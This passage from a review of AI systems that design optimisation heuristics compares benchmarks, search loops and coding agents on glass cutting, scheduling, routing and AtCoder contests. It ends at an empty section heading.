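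Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that working code is often not competitive. Their benchmark, *FrontierOR*, compared models' programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on 180 large-scale tasks from published optimisation research. With one attempt, the best model beat Gurobi on both solution quality and efficiency in only 31% of cases.

### How the programs used their time

The paper does not describe the algorithms inside the from-scratch programs, but its appendices show how they behaved. The table gives the total processor hours for all held-out runs:

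| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass cutting, 45 runs | 1.0 | 354.8 | 349.9 | 178.6 |
| Grid maintenance, 45 runs | 42.6 | 43.0 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Truck loading, 315 runs | 100.8 | 543.5 | 2.1 | 8.3 |

Kimi's glass cutter used about 80 seconds of processor time per run, although it could have used eight processors for an hour. It seems to have stopped because it had no more options to try. DeepSeek's truck loader averaged 24 seconds and reached the same cost on every instance in all three runs, despite different random seeds, so it probably builds one plan by fixed rules and then stops. The truck loader was DeepSeek's seventh version, and the glass cutter was Kimi's 46th.

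Using more processor time did not make up for poor search methods either. GLM's glass cutter kept nearly all eight processors busy for the full hour and used twice as much processor time as the champion, but wasted about four times as much glass. Its truck loader used about 65 times as much processor time as the human solver and had the worst results of all. The truck figures may miss some background processes, but hardly enough to change the comparison.

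### Why valid solutions came easily

A solver can often satisfy hard constraints by building its solution one step at a time and never taking a forbidden step. Libralesso and Fontan's glass-cutting solver adds panes in the order they will leave the plate, and considers a pane only if every pane that must precede it is already in the plan, so it cannot break the ordering rule. The greedy frameworks in earlier sections kept tours and packings valid in the same way.

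The checker also helped by reporting the fault when a plan breaks a rule, so the agent can correct the code and retest it on a single instance within minutes. With similar feedback, a much weaker model fixed most of the failing programs in the 3D packing experiments.

Two of the industrial problems also have rules that are easy to satisfy with wasteful, expensive solutions. In truck loading, a solver that cannot fit a stack into the planned trucks is allowed to order an extra one, so it can produce a valid solution by sending out many trucks half empty. In glass cutting, a solver can usually avoid a defect or an awkward combination by moving on to unused glass.

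That option doesn't exist in grid maintenance, because all the jobs must finish by a fixed date within limited resources. The agents' 134 valid runs out of 135 are therefore more impressive there than on the other problems. The human-written solver failed in 21 of its 45 runs and found no valid schedule for six of the 15 instances. In truck loading, it failed in every run on 14 instances. A company that needs an answer every day might reasonably keep an agent's program as a backup, even if its plans cost 20% more.

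### What makes a good glass cutter

Libralesso and Fontan's account of how they arrived at their winning method helps explain why good cutting plans were so much harder to produce than valid ones. They began with standard approaches such as local search and evolutionary algorithms, but had trouble finding changes to a plan that worked well. A greedy program was fast but produced mediocre plans. A best-first search, which keeps all its partial plans and always extends the most promising one, solved small instances but ran out of memory on larger ones.

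They then limited the best-first search to D partial plans, making it discard the worst ones whenever it held more. With D = 1, the search is greedy. A larger D gives better plans but takes longer, and a search with too large a D may not finish in time. The program therefore starts with a small D and restarts with a larger one each time it finishes. Libralesso and Fontan write that this simple change worked better than they expected, and better than beam search, a more established method they tried on the same problem.

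Libralesso and Fontan also had to decide which partial plans were most promising. They first ranked them by the area wasted so far. This filled the early plates with small panes, which leave little waste, and left the large panes for the end, where they caused a lot of waste. Suppose that one partial plan has used 10 square metres of glass for small panes and wasted 1, while another has used 20 for large panes and wasted 1.2. The first would rank higher because it has wasted less in total, even though it has wasted 10% of its glass and the other only 6%. They switched to ranking plans by the percentage of glass wasted, and in another version they also divided this by the average size of the panes packed so far, to favour plans that had packed the large panes early.

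A program can have a poor ranking rule and still pass every check. The evaluation score measures only how much glass the plans waste, so the designer has to look at the plans to work out why they waste too much. The mistake may also be far from where the waste appears. In this case, the program wasted glass on the last plates because of how it had filled the first ones.

*An anytime tree search algorithm for two-dimensional two- and three-staged guillotine packing* (2020) reports that the same design is competitive with specialised methods on several other cutting problems, and matches or beats the best of those methods on some problems. It attributes these results to a way of building plans that avoids producing the same plan in many equivalent forms, and to a search that can compare partial plans of different sizes. The agents were therefore competing against a method with some value beyond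 the contest.

The agents also had little time to find anything comparable. If every glass-cutting program used its full 15 minutes per run, each evaluation took 45 minutes and all 50 took about a day and a half. The human-built solvers draw on years of work by specialists and, in flow-shop scheduling, on half a century of research, according to Libralesso and colleagues. The agents knew much of this research from training, but the study does not test whether they would have caught up with a larger budget.

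### Improving an existing solver

Lv and colleagues also gave the agents the source code of each human solver and asked them to improve it. The development budget was again 50 evaluations on the three contest problems, while the flow-shop campaigns stopped at different points. On the travelling salesman problem, the agents' changes did no better on the held-out maps than a smaller population did. On the other four problems, every agent improved on the solver that it received. The ranges below cover all the agents that took part, including GPT-6 Astra on flow-shop improvement:

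| | Supplied solver | Improved by agents | Written from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop, gap | 2.05% | 0.45 to 1.08% | −0.46 to −0.22% |
| Glass cutting, waste | 5.34% | 5.19 to 5.32% | 18.7 to 27.4% |
| Grid maintenance, risk score | 17,166 | 16,959 to 16,987 | 16,696 to 17,888 |
| Grid maintenance, valid runs out of 45 | 24 | 27 to 38 | 44 to 45 |
| Truck loading, gap | 0.42% | −0.29 to 0.27% | 21.7 to 63.4% |
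| Truck loading, valid runs out of 315 | 271 | 271 to 299 | 315 |

The improvements in glass cutting were small but carried over to new instances. Kimi had written the most wasteful of the three from-scratch programs, but it improved the champion's solver the most. Its version reduced waste on 13 of the 15 held-out instances and left it unchanged on the other two. GLM's version also wasted slightly less than the original on average, but it exceeded the memory limit in a third of its runs.

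In truck loading, Kimi's version produced plans that were on average 0.29% cheaper than the best from any contest team. It completed 28 more valid runs than the original solver but used six times as much processor time. The original left most of its computing allowance unused, so part of Kimi's gain may come from using the available processors, which is useful but isn't a new algorithm. GLM and DeepSeek made smaller improvements with almost no extra computing.

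Agents have also improved other code written by experts. In *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*, agents worked on a leading program for finding minimum cuts, the lowest-weight sets of links whose removal splits a network in two. They looked for slow parts of the program, tested each change on a fixed set of instances, and then kept or discarded it. They found significant speed-ups even though the program's developers had already tuned it extensively by hand. This is an easier task than designing a heuristic, because the program is exact, so its answers stay the same and only its running time changes.

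A strong solver contains the kind of knowledge that Libralesso and Fontan had to work out, such as how to rank partial plans. An agent that starts from their code doesn't have to rediscover that knowledge.

### When starting fresh worked better

In flow-shop scheduling, being given a human-written solver seems to have held the agents back, although they could have discarded it and started again. All three did better when they wrote their own. GLM's gap was 0.45% when it improved the human solver and −0.45% when it wrote its own. The corresponding gaps were 0.69% and −0.22% for Kimi, and 1.08% and −0.46% for DeepSeek.

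GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek appear to have kept the basic structure of iterated greedy, which removes some jobs from a schedule, puts each one back in the best available position, and repeats. According to Lv and colleagues, GLM changed how the program evaluates neighbouring schedules, how it disturbs them and when it accepts a worse one. Kimi changed the starting schedule and the choice of jobs to remove, and DeepSeek changed how the program restarts and rebuilds. GPT-6 Astra, which did not write a solver from scratch, made similar changes and reached 0.53%. All of these changes can improve an iterated greedy method without replacing it.

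An agent that starts with working code has good reason to keep it, because a small change often improves the score at once, whereas a new design may score worse until the agent has debugged and tuned it. With only 50 evaluations, the agent may settle for small improvements. An agent that starts without a solver has to consider which kind of algorithm suits the problem.

Algorithms that don't use iterated greedy can also do well here. The beam search of Libralesso and colleagues builds schedules from both ends towards the middle and keeps only the most promising partial schedules at each step. It set new records on almost all the instances with at least 500 jobs and 40 machines. The agents' from-scratch programs also had their largest advantage on instances with 40 or 60 machines.

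But nobody has shown that those programs use a different structure. They may also be iterated greedy methods, with better code. Programming details matter a great deal in this problem: one well-known shortcut makes testing every position for a job roughly n times faster in a schedule of n jobs. If the agents' own programs were just faster, the result would reflect slow old code rather than a limit of the inherited frameworks. The improvement campaigns also took place earlier and used differing numbers of evaluations; DeepSeek's ended after 41 attempts. These differences could explain some of the reversal, but probably not all of it, since it appeared with all three agents.

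On grid maintenance, the results were similar for two of the three models. The programs that Kimi and DeepSeek wrote from scratch found better schedules than their improved versions of the human solver, and DeepSeek's used a third of the processor time. GLM found better schedules by improving the human solver. But all three models had far more valid runs with their own programs, which suggests that the improved versions kept some of the original solver's unreliability. Lv and colleagues warn that the two sets of grid runs used different machines and settings, so this comparison is less exact than the one for flow-shop scheduling.

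On the travelling salesman problem, glass cutting and truck loading, every agent did much better with the human code. The supplied solvers were strong on those three problems and weaker on the two where starting from scratch helped, so whether a framework helps or confines an agent may depend on how good the framework is. But with only five problems, other differences between them could produce the same pattern. A direct test would be to give the same agents a weak and a strong solver for the same problem, such as the greedy glass-cutting solver that Libralesso and Fontan abandoned and the one they won with.

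## Do human-built search loops still help?

In most of these systems, people supply a search loop as well as a framework. The simplest parts of that loop clearly help. Models write better heuristics when a program tests each attempt, reports the score and keeps the best one. The evidence is much weaker for the elaborate parts, such as populations, specialised prompts and separate reflection steps, and stronger models may need them less. Coding agents, which plan their own search, have done about as well as the best fixed loop tested with the same model.

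### Sampling without a search

FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo were tested with different models, starting points and budgets, so it was hard to tell how much each search loop contributed. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared all three under the same conditions. It added a simple baseline, (1+1)-EPS, which shows the model the best function so far, asks for another, and keeps the new one if it scores better.

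The benchmark had four tasks. One was to build admissible sets, which FunSearch used for its result on cap-set capacity. Two were versions of online bin packing, and the last was the travelling salesman problem with guided local search. In each task, the model wrote one function inside a human-built framework. Each run tested 10,000 functions, and Zhang and colleagues repeated every experiment five times.

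Nine models first wrote 10,000 functions each without any search. The prompt described the problem and gave a starting function, but never included the results of earlier attempts. For eight of the models, the best functions were on average 4.2% to 4.6% worse than the best known results. Among these eight, stronger models had no advantage. The gap was 4.63% for Claude 3 Opus, 4.44% for GPT-4 and 4.21% for the much weaker StarCoder. The ninth model, which was older and much smaller, had a gap of 9.15%.

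Taking more samples did not help much either. When GPT-3.5 wrote 100,000 functions, its best ones were barely better than those from smaller samples. The simple baseline did better on average with the same model and only 500 queries. With CodeLlama-7B, one of the smallest models, the baseline also beat plain sampling from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These comparisons may overstate the advantage of search because they show the spread of the top samples, while a designer would keep only the best one.

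No search loop was clearly the best. EoH led on the travelling salesman problem, but the simple baseline was competitive on every task except one version of bin packing. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a good case for using search instead of sampling, but not for using a complicated search instead of a simple one.

### SimpleEvol's minimal loop

*SimpleEvol*, from September 2026, applies Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" to heuristic design. Sutton observed that general methods that can use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. If the same holds here, human-designed search rules should become less useful as models improve.

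The SimpleEvol loop follows a single line of attempts:

1. The model writes a function and describes it in at most 50 words.
2. The loop tests the function and returns its score, its running time and any error message.
3. The model writes the next function, with its recent attempts and their results still in the prompt.
4. After every five attempts, the model condenses the history into notes of up to 300 words. The loop deletes the older records and puts the best function so far back into the prompt.

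This removes the population, the rules for choosing parents and the separate prompts for combining and mutating programs. The model has instructions to record, reflect, compare and plan, but it decides what to try. It still writes one function within an existing framework (greedy tour construction, ant colony optimisation or guided local search), so the task is at level 2 on the scale of design freedom.

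To compare loops, the researchers devised a measure of how much people have built into each one:

complexity = M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q)

M is the number of main modules, such as the model that writes code and a rule that selects parents. K is the number of kinds of request to the model, and Q is the average number of model calls per run. The tested version of EoH has two modules, four kinds of request and 828 calls, which gives 2 + 4 + 2.92 = 8.92. SimpleEvol scores 1 + 2 + 3.00 = 6.00.

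The measure is rough. It gives one extra kind of request the same weight as a tenfold increase in calls. It also does not count SimpleEvol's memory as a module, although that memory determines what information the model has about earlier attempts.

### Results with ten models

The researchers ran each loop three times with each of ten models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, and tested about 820 functions per run. The table includes MCTS-AHD, which arranges candidates in a tree and chooses which branches to develop. Each gap is an average over three problem sizes. The baseline is near-optimal tours for the travelling salesman problem and another ant colony system for vehicle routing.

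| Loop | Complexity | TSP, ten models | TSP, GPT-5-mini | Routing, ten models | Routing, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 12.58% | 6.91% | 5.08% | 2.97% |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 12.75% | 7.73% | 6.05% | 3.44% |
| EoH | 8.9 | 14.22% | 8.59% | 5.54% | 3.90% |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 14.48% | 10.05% | 5.59% | 3.61% |
| MCTS-AHD | 10.2 | 13.55% | 9.75% | 4.84% | 3.71% |

SimpleEvol had the best results with GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the ten models. But its average lead on the travelling salesman problem was tiny, and another loop beat it with five of the models. The most complex loop had the best average on vehicle routing.

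The routing results do depend on model strength in the way the bitter lesson predicts. MCTS-AHD beat SimpleEvol with each of the five weakest models and lost to it with each of the five strongest. This is probably the study's best evidence that stronger models need less structure, although three of SimpleEvol's five wins were by less than 0.3 percentage points.

On the travelling salesman problem, the choice of model could matter more than the loop. Of the loops run with GPT-5-mini, ReEvo had the worst result, but its 10.05% was still better than any loop achieved with any other model. GPT-5-mini's best function in SimpleEvol also did much more than score the next leg and included a better construction method inside the component. Each time the framework calls it to choose the next city, the function plans a route through all the remaining cities by inserting them one at a time, then returns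 only the first city on that route. This is possible because the framework passes the function the full table of distances.

*SimpleEvol* scores each combination of loop and model as 1 divided by the average gap, then fits a line for each loop to show how the score rises with the model's results on four general benchmarks. For the travelling salesman problem, the slopes are 2.19 for SimpleEvol, 1.82 for FunSearch, 1.51 for EoH, 0.82 for ReEvo and 0.75 for MCTS-AHD. The order is the same for vehicle routing, and the simpler loops have steeper slopes on both problems.

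These slopes depend heavily on GPT-5-mini. Because the score divides by the gap, the same improvement counts for more when the gap is small: going from 10% to 9% adds 1.1 to the score, while going from 5% to 4% adds 5. Without GPT-5-mini, the paper's figures give slopes of about 0.61 for SimpleEvol, 0.59 for FunSearch, 0.39 for EoH and 0.07 for ReEvo. The order stays the same, but SimpleEvol's lead over FunSearch almost disappears. The researchers write that no single model dominates their estimates, but that is hard to accept for this problem.

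The third problem, flow-shop scheduling, does little to support the trend. On new instances of the same kind as the training set, the four loops' average gaps ranged only from 2.95% to 3.00%. On a standard benchmark with different numbers of jobs and machines, SimpleEvol had the best result with eight of the ten models, but stronger models tended to do worse in every loop. In SimpleEvol, for example, DeepSeek-v3's functions had a gap of 0.24%, while the stronger Qwen3-235B-Thinking's had a gap of 1.12%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have exploited patterns in the training instances that don't hold elsewhere.

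### Even the minimal loop needs careful design

SimpleEvol still contains several human choices, and some of them matter a great deal. The researchers removed or changed parts of the loop one at a time, using GPT-4.1-nano and averaging over five runs:

| Version of the loop | TSP, 50 cities | Routing, 50 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Full SimpleEvol | 10.00% | 3.08% |
| Without scores, times and error messages | 11.67% | 6.01% |
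| Notes every ten attempts instead of five | 12.88% | 6.01% |
| Without notes | 13.24% | 7.38% |
| Without the best function so far | 14.56% | 11.49% |

Performance fell most when the model was no longer shown the best function, and showing it that function is also the main idea of the (1+1)-EPS baseline. The timing of the notes had a surprisingly large effect. With notes every ten attempts, SimpleEvol would have done worse on 50-city maps than all four other loops, which had gaps of 10.8% to 12.6% with the same model. So its success depends on a well-chosen setting as well as on having fewer parts.

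Some researchers think loops need more structure. Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, argue that a score gives the model too little information about why a heuristic fails. Their system, LaGO, has an "analyst" model write small programs that measure features of the solutions. In a delivery problem, one feature might be the number of vans that leave half empty. The model that writes the heuristics then receives each feature's average, range, and values in the best and worst solutions. LaGO also combines heuristics that do well on different training instances.

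LaGO's reported gains on four practical problems, including airline crew scheduling, are up to 0.17 on held-out instances, measured by an index that combines the share of valid solutions with their quality. LaGO also evolves two components together, while earlier systems changed only one, so the gains may not come from better feedback alone.

### Agents and fixed loops with the same model

A coding agent can do this kind of analysis without a dedicated module, since it can open a poor solution and write a script to measure it. Lv and colleagues compared such an agent with two fixed loops, ReEvo and OpenEvolve, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all three. The task was to improve a solver that people had written. These are the results on held-out instances:

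| | Supplied solver | ReEvo | OpenEvolve | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop, gap | 2.05% | 1.94% | 0.91% | 1.08% |
| Travelling salesman, gap | 2.24% | not run | 0.041% | 0.020% |
| Glass cutting, waste | 5.345% | not run | 5.345% | 5.300% |
| Grid maintenance, gap on six instances | 3.20% | not run | 2.66% | 2.41% |
| Grid maintenance, valid runs out of 45 | 24 | not run | 34 | 34 |

ReEvo's poor result probably has more to do with how little it could change than with how it searched. It could rewrite only the one function people had chosen, the rule that removes jobs from a schedule.

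OpenEvolve could edit the whole program, so it makes a fairer comparison. It beat the agent on flow-shop scheduling but found worse solutions on the other three problems. On the travelling salesman problem, both beat the supplied solver run with a smaller population on the training maps, but neither matched its 0.014% on the larger maps.

On glass cutting, OpenEvolve used all 50 evaluations and returned the program it had started with. The agent reduced waste on five of the 15 instances and left it unchanged on the other ten. On grid maintenance, the agent's schedules were slightly better where both programs were reliable, but its program found a valid schedule for only 12 of the 15 instances, compared with 13 for OpenEvolve's.

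Lv and colleagues conclude that fixed workflows had no consistent advantage. That is a fair reading, but the agent's advantage was also small, and each result again comes from a single development campaign.

The choice of agent and model also mattered more than the choice between the agent and OpenEvolve. On flow-shop scheduling, the agent running GLM-5.3 reached 0.45%, about half the figure for either method with DeepSeek. But on the travelling salesman problem, OpenEvolve with DeepSeek beat the agents running GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra.

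### What each approach offers

A fixed loop can use islands or restarts to keep the search varied. An agent may instead keep improving its first reasonable design, as the agents given a flow-shop solver seem to have done.

A loop with a population can also test many programs at once, while each attempt in SimpleEvol has to wait for the previous result. On the travelling salesman problem, a SimpleEvol run took 10.6 hours on average, compared with 5.2 for EoH and 3.6 for ReEvo. FunSearch took even longer than SimpleEvol, so a population doesn't guarantee a fast run.

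An agent's main advantage is that it can find out why a program does badly. In glass cutting, for instance, it can inspect the plates for signs of a poor ranking rule, which can't be identified from the total waste alone.

An agent can also make changes that only work together. Suppose a faster way of storing tours requires edits in three files. A loop that tests each edit separately will discard the first one because it breaks the program. An agent can finish all three and check the result on one small instance before running a full evaluation.

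Designers can combine the two approaches. For example, several agents could start independently while a simple loop keeps the best programs and restarts the agents that get stuck.

### Equal evaluations can hide unequal costs

OpenEvolve and the agent each had 50 full evaluations on the two contest problems. Lv and colleagues warn that this doesn't equalise development time, the number of model calls or total computing. The agent could also run partial tests between full evaluations. In flow-shop scheduling, the one problem where the agent lost, OpenEvolve could use up to 50 evaluations, but the agents' campaigns stopped at different points.

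SimpleEvol's comparison has a similar problem. All the loops tested about the same number of functions, but on the travelling salesman problem SimpleEvol sent the models an average of 4.5 million input tokens per run, while EoH sent 0.7 million.

A limit of 50 evaluations probably favours agents over search loops. A population of 20 programs uses 20 evaluations before evolution begins, and Zhang and colleagues gave their loops 10,000. But a low limit is realistic for slow solvers. If a full evaluation of a glass-cutting program takes 45 minutes, 10,000 in a row would take more than ten months. A bin-packing rule takes seconds to evaluate, so a loop can make thousands of blind attempts, and an agent's careful diagnosis saves much less time.

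Lv and colleagues used the fixed loops only on existing solvers, not to develop new ones from scratch. So none of these studies compares an agent with an evolutionary loop, using the same model and total budget, on a problem where the designer has to choose the whole algorithm.

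## How do models fare on new problems for which no method has been published?

Decades of research have been published on the travelling salesman problem and flow-shop scheduling, and coding agents know much of it from training. A programming contest is a harder test of design, because the problem is new, no solver exists and people face the same deadline. AI systems now do very well in these contests. In July 2026, an OpenAI system won the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a year after coming second. However, many contest problems suit general strategies that people and models already know, and the programs run for only a few seconds, so a system can win without writing anything as refined as a mature solver.

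### AtCoder's heuristic contests

AtCoder, a Japanese company, holds 10 to 18 heuristic contests a year. Each contest has a single new problem and usually draws about 1,000 people. Short contests last around four hours, and long ones last one or two weeks (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025, *ALE-Bench*).

In one short contest, the program had to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan a short route to complete them. The route had to start and end at a depot and reach each order's pick-up point before its drop-off point. The program had two seconds per input.

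AtCoder supplies the problem statement, a generator of sample inputs, a scorer and a tool that draws solutions, but no solver. Contestants submit complete programs, so this is level 4 on the scale of design freedom. Each program runs on 50 to 300 hidden inputs, usually for two to ten seconds each. Contestants see their score at once and can keep submitting better versions. The final ranking uses these scores in short contests, and scores on a larger set of new inputs in long ones.

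### Machines that build machines

In one well-documented case from December 2025, an AI system won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (AHC058), a four-hour contest. The system, ALE-Agent, was built by the Japanese company Sakana AI and finished ahead of 804 human contestants. In the contest's problem, some machines produce apples, others produce the machines that produce apples, and so on. Each contestant's program has to plan 500 steps, choosing which machines to upgrade and in what order.

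A much simplified version shows why this is hard. Suppose ten steps remain and there are two machines, both switched off. The apple-maker makes one apple per step. The machine-maker adds one apple-maker per step, even while the apple-makers are off. The planner can switch on one type now and the other after five steps.

If it starts with the apple-maker, it gets 5 apples in the first five steps and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 in the last five, which makes 20. If it starts with the machine-maker, it gets nothing in the first five steps and 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 40 in the last five.

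A greedy planner that counts only the apples each choice would produce by itself switches on the apple-maker first, because the machine-maker alone produces none. ALE-Agent's program used a rule called "virtual power", which values machines that aren't running yet as if they already had some use. In the example, if the planner treats the apple-maker as already running, the machine-maker is worth 45 extra apples over the ten steps, so the planner switches on the machine-maker first.

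Improving a finished plan is also difficult. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, explains that changing one step at a time rarely lets a search switch to a different overall strategy. The organisers expected contestants to use a quick solver to compare many rough plans, then spend the remaining time refining the promising ones with simulated annealing.

ALE-Agent's program also built plans greedily and refined them by simulated annealing. But its annealing included three kinds of large move, which used the greedy method to rebuild much of the plan at once. According to Sakana AI's analysis, these moves contributed significantly to the final score. The program also had a fast simulator and precomputed tables, so it could test more changes in the time available. The human runner-up, yosupo, used large moves too. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had not anticipated this kind of annealing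 and was impressed by it. He thought people had done better on the greedy part, though.

ALE-Agent had no solver to start from, but people at Sakana AI had put knowledge about optimisation methods into the system and built its search loop. The loop generates many programs at once, summarises the results and uses the summaries in the next round. During the contest, the system made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or one call every three seconds on average. The run cost about $1,300.

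### From 154th place to first

Results in live contests improved quickly:

| Contest | System | Time allowed | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC046, 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 154th |
| AHC047, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 21st |
| World finals, July 2025 | OpenAI | 10 hours | 2nd |
| AHC058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | 1st |
| World finals, July 2026 | OpenAI | 2 days | 1st |

The first two entries used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In AHC047, ALE-Agent began with a simple simulated annealing program and gradually gave it more varied moves, which took it from 82nd place to 21st. It also found a way to estimate scores quickly instead of computing them exactly. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* attributes much of the success to the number of candidate programs ALE-Agent generated. A person might revise a program a dozen times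 in four hours, while ALE-Agent generated hundreds or thousands.

The human contestants are much stronger in the finals than in ordinary contests. After its win, ALE-Agent had a rating of 2592, which would have put it 66th among active contestants. One 2026 finalist, who had come fifth the year before, had a rating of 3134, according to AtCoder.

The 2025 problem, "Group Commands and Wall Planning", limited each run to two seconds, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*. OpenAI's model worked without human help for the full ten hours. It led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. OpenAI didn't reveal which model it had used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially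 adapted.

The 2026 contest ran over two days. New inputs decided the final ranking, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, so contestants could not win by fitting their programs to the provisional tests. The organisers had chosen a problem they expected to suit people. OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

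The system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness (the code around the model) that let it use more computation during the contest. It had no internet access. These details come from Borys Minaiev of OpenAI, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). OpenAI sponsored both finals, but AtCoder ran the tests that determined the ranking.

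### Forty past contests

A single contest may happen to suit a system, so Imajuku and colleagues turned 40 past problems into a benchmark, ALE-Bench. They convert each program's rank into AtCoder's "performance" score, which usually lies between 0 and 3,500 and averages 1,260 for people.

In the first tests, models wrote a single program and got up to four more tries if it failed to run properly. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged a score of 1,044, and no model reached 2,000 on any problem. When models could spend four hours revising their programs, o4-mini averaged 1,520, better than about 78% of people.

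Imajuku and colleagues then compared agents on a subset of five short and five long contests. All the versions below used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had up to four hours:

| | Short contests | Long contests | All ten | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a general coding agent | 726 | 1,080 | 903 | $3 |
| Basic ALE-Agent | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 | $8 |
| With advice on algorithms | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 | $11 |
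| With advice and a wider search | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100 |

OpenHands often stopped early. The advice seems to have helped in short contests and hurt in long ones, although five problems of each kind are too few to be sure. Most of the improvement came with the wider search, which developed several versions of each promising program and produced about 1,000 programs per problem.

Imajuku and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble matching people's sophisticated solutions in long contests. But the models had four hours even on problems that people had a week or more to solve, so their weaker results may reflect the shorter time as well as a lack of ability. The 2026 final, where people and OpenAI's model had the same two days, gives this explanation some support, but the model was also much newer.

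The results of o4-mini were also uneven. Its AtCoder rating put it in the top 12% of people, but the rating scale rewards a few very good results and hardly penalises bad ones. The model reached a performance score of 1,600 on 32.5% of the problems, while people with similar ratings did so 56.2% of the time.

A model may have seen the winning programs for past problems in training. Imajuku and colleagues found no notable difference in performance between contests held before and after each model's training cut-off. One of the researchers, a contest organiser, read the 12 model-written programs that reached 2,000 in the four-hour tests and found no signs of copying.

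One past contest, AHC039, allows a rough comparison between designing a component and designing a whole heuristic. Veličković and colleagues estimated that their human-written solver, with a scoring function evolved by FunSearch, would have finished between 9th and 17th. Sakana AI says that ALE-Agent's best program, which the agent wrote in full, would have finished 5th. This shows that a human-written solver was no longer necessary for a high place. Writing the whole program may not explain the better result, though, because ALE-Agent used a much stronger model than the Gemini 1.5 Flash in the earlier experiment.

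### Three benchmarks of complete programs

Other benchmarks also require complete programs, but for problems that researchers have already studied. The largest are *CO-Bench*, by Sun and colleagues, and *FrontierOR*. *HeuriGym* (2025) is smaller and excludes the most familiar problems.

| | CO-Bench | HeuriGym | FrontierOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 36, mostly from a classic library | 9 from science and engineering | 180 from research papers |
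| Time per instance | 10 seconds | 10 to 300 seconds, mostly 10 | Up to an hour |
| Main reference | Best-known solutions | Expert results | Gurobi |

CO-Bench scores each answer by taking its objective value and the best-known one, then dividing the smaller by the larger. A score of 1 matches the best-known solution, and an invalid answer scores 0. With one attempt, o3-mini averaged 0.57. When it could revise its best program repeatedly, it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.80 for human experts who had half an hour per problem. The experts were the researchers themselves, who could use any tools, including AI.

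The best model-written programs beat the experts on 25 of the 36 problems but beat the best-known solutions on only three. How strong the programs look therefore depends on whether the human solutions they are compared with took half an hour or many years to produce.

**HeuriGym** leaves out any problem whose most-cited paper has 1,000 or more citations, so that a model is less likely to recall a standard method. Its nine problems include protein design, airline crew planning and several tasks from chip design. The model receives a problem description and the input and output formats, but no hint about the algorithm. It can revise its program using about five small instances before the final test on larger ones.

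The benchmark combines two measures. Yield is the share of instances with a valid solution. Quality is the average of the expert's cost divided by the program's cost on those instances, with each ratio capped at 1. The index is then

index = 2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield)

and experts score 1. The best models in the first tests, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 0.6. A program could get this score by matching the experts on 43% of instances and failing on the rest, or by solving every instance at about 2.3 times the expert's cost. The first program might be very useful once someone had fixed its faults, while the second would need a better algorithm.

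**FrontierOR** counts a program as successful if its solution is valid, at most 1% worse than Gurobi's, and ready at least as soon. The problem descriptions contain no mathematical formulation or hint about the method. When models write a single program per problem, the best success rate was 31% in the first tests. Claude Fable 5 reached 39% in the newest results, which cover 12 models.

The researchers also wrote their own versions of the specialist algorithms from the source papers. The table shows how often each kind of program met the standard, including on a subset of 50 hard problems:

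| Program | Reference | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, one attempt | Gurobi | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5, one attempt | Specialist algorithm | 22% | 20% |
| Best search loop | Gurobi | not run | 78% |
| Specialist algorithm | Gurobi | 63% | 67% |

Claude Fable 5 did better on the hard problems because Gurobi performs worse on them and often runs for its full hour. When the specialist algorithms replaced Gurobi as the reference, the success rate on these problems fell from 51% to 20%. Most of the fall came from the time requirement. Without that requirement, Claude Fable 5 met the standard on 53% of hard instances against Gurobi and 51% against the specialist algorithms, so the specialist algorithms' main advantage on this benchmark was speed.

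Three search loops, including OpenEvolve and EoH, used GPT-5.6 Sol to revise programs written in one attempt. With only 20 evaluations per problem, they raised the success rate on held-out instances from 51% to between 76% and 78%. That is higher than the specialist algorithms' 67%, but both results were measured against Gurobi, so they don't show which would win a direct comparison. The researchers' Python versions of the specialist algorithms may also be weaker than the originals.

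Because every problem comes from a published paper, the researchers tested how much the models had memorized. They gave each model only a paper's title and asked it to describe the algorithm. Claude Fable 5 gave accurate, specific details for 103 of the 180 papers. But its success rate on problems from the other 77 was 42%, slightly higher than its rate on the full set, so memorization probably doesn't explain its lead.

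A competition in early 2027 will test agents on many problems, as these benchmarks do, and will include new ones, as a contest does. In *The FrontierOR Challenge*, Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) ask teams to build agents that can design solvers for all of these problems. The qualifying stage uses 60 problems from the FrontierOR benchmark, and the final in February will use new problems from outside it. In the main track, programs will have between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per instance and can't use commercial solvers such as Gurobi.

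### How new is a new problem?

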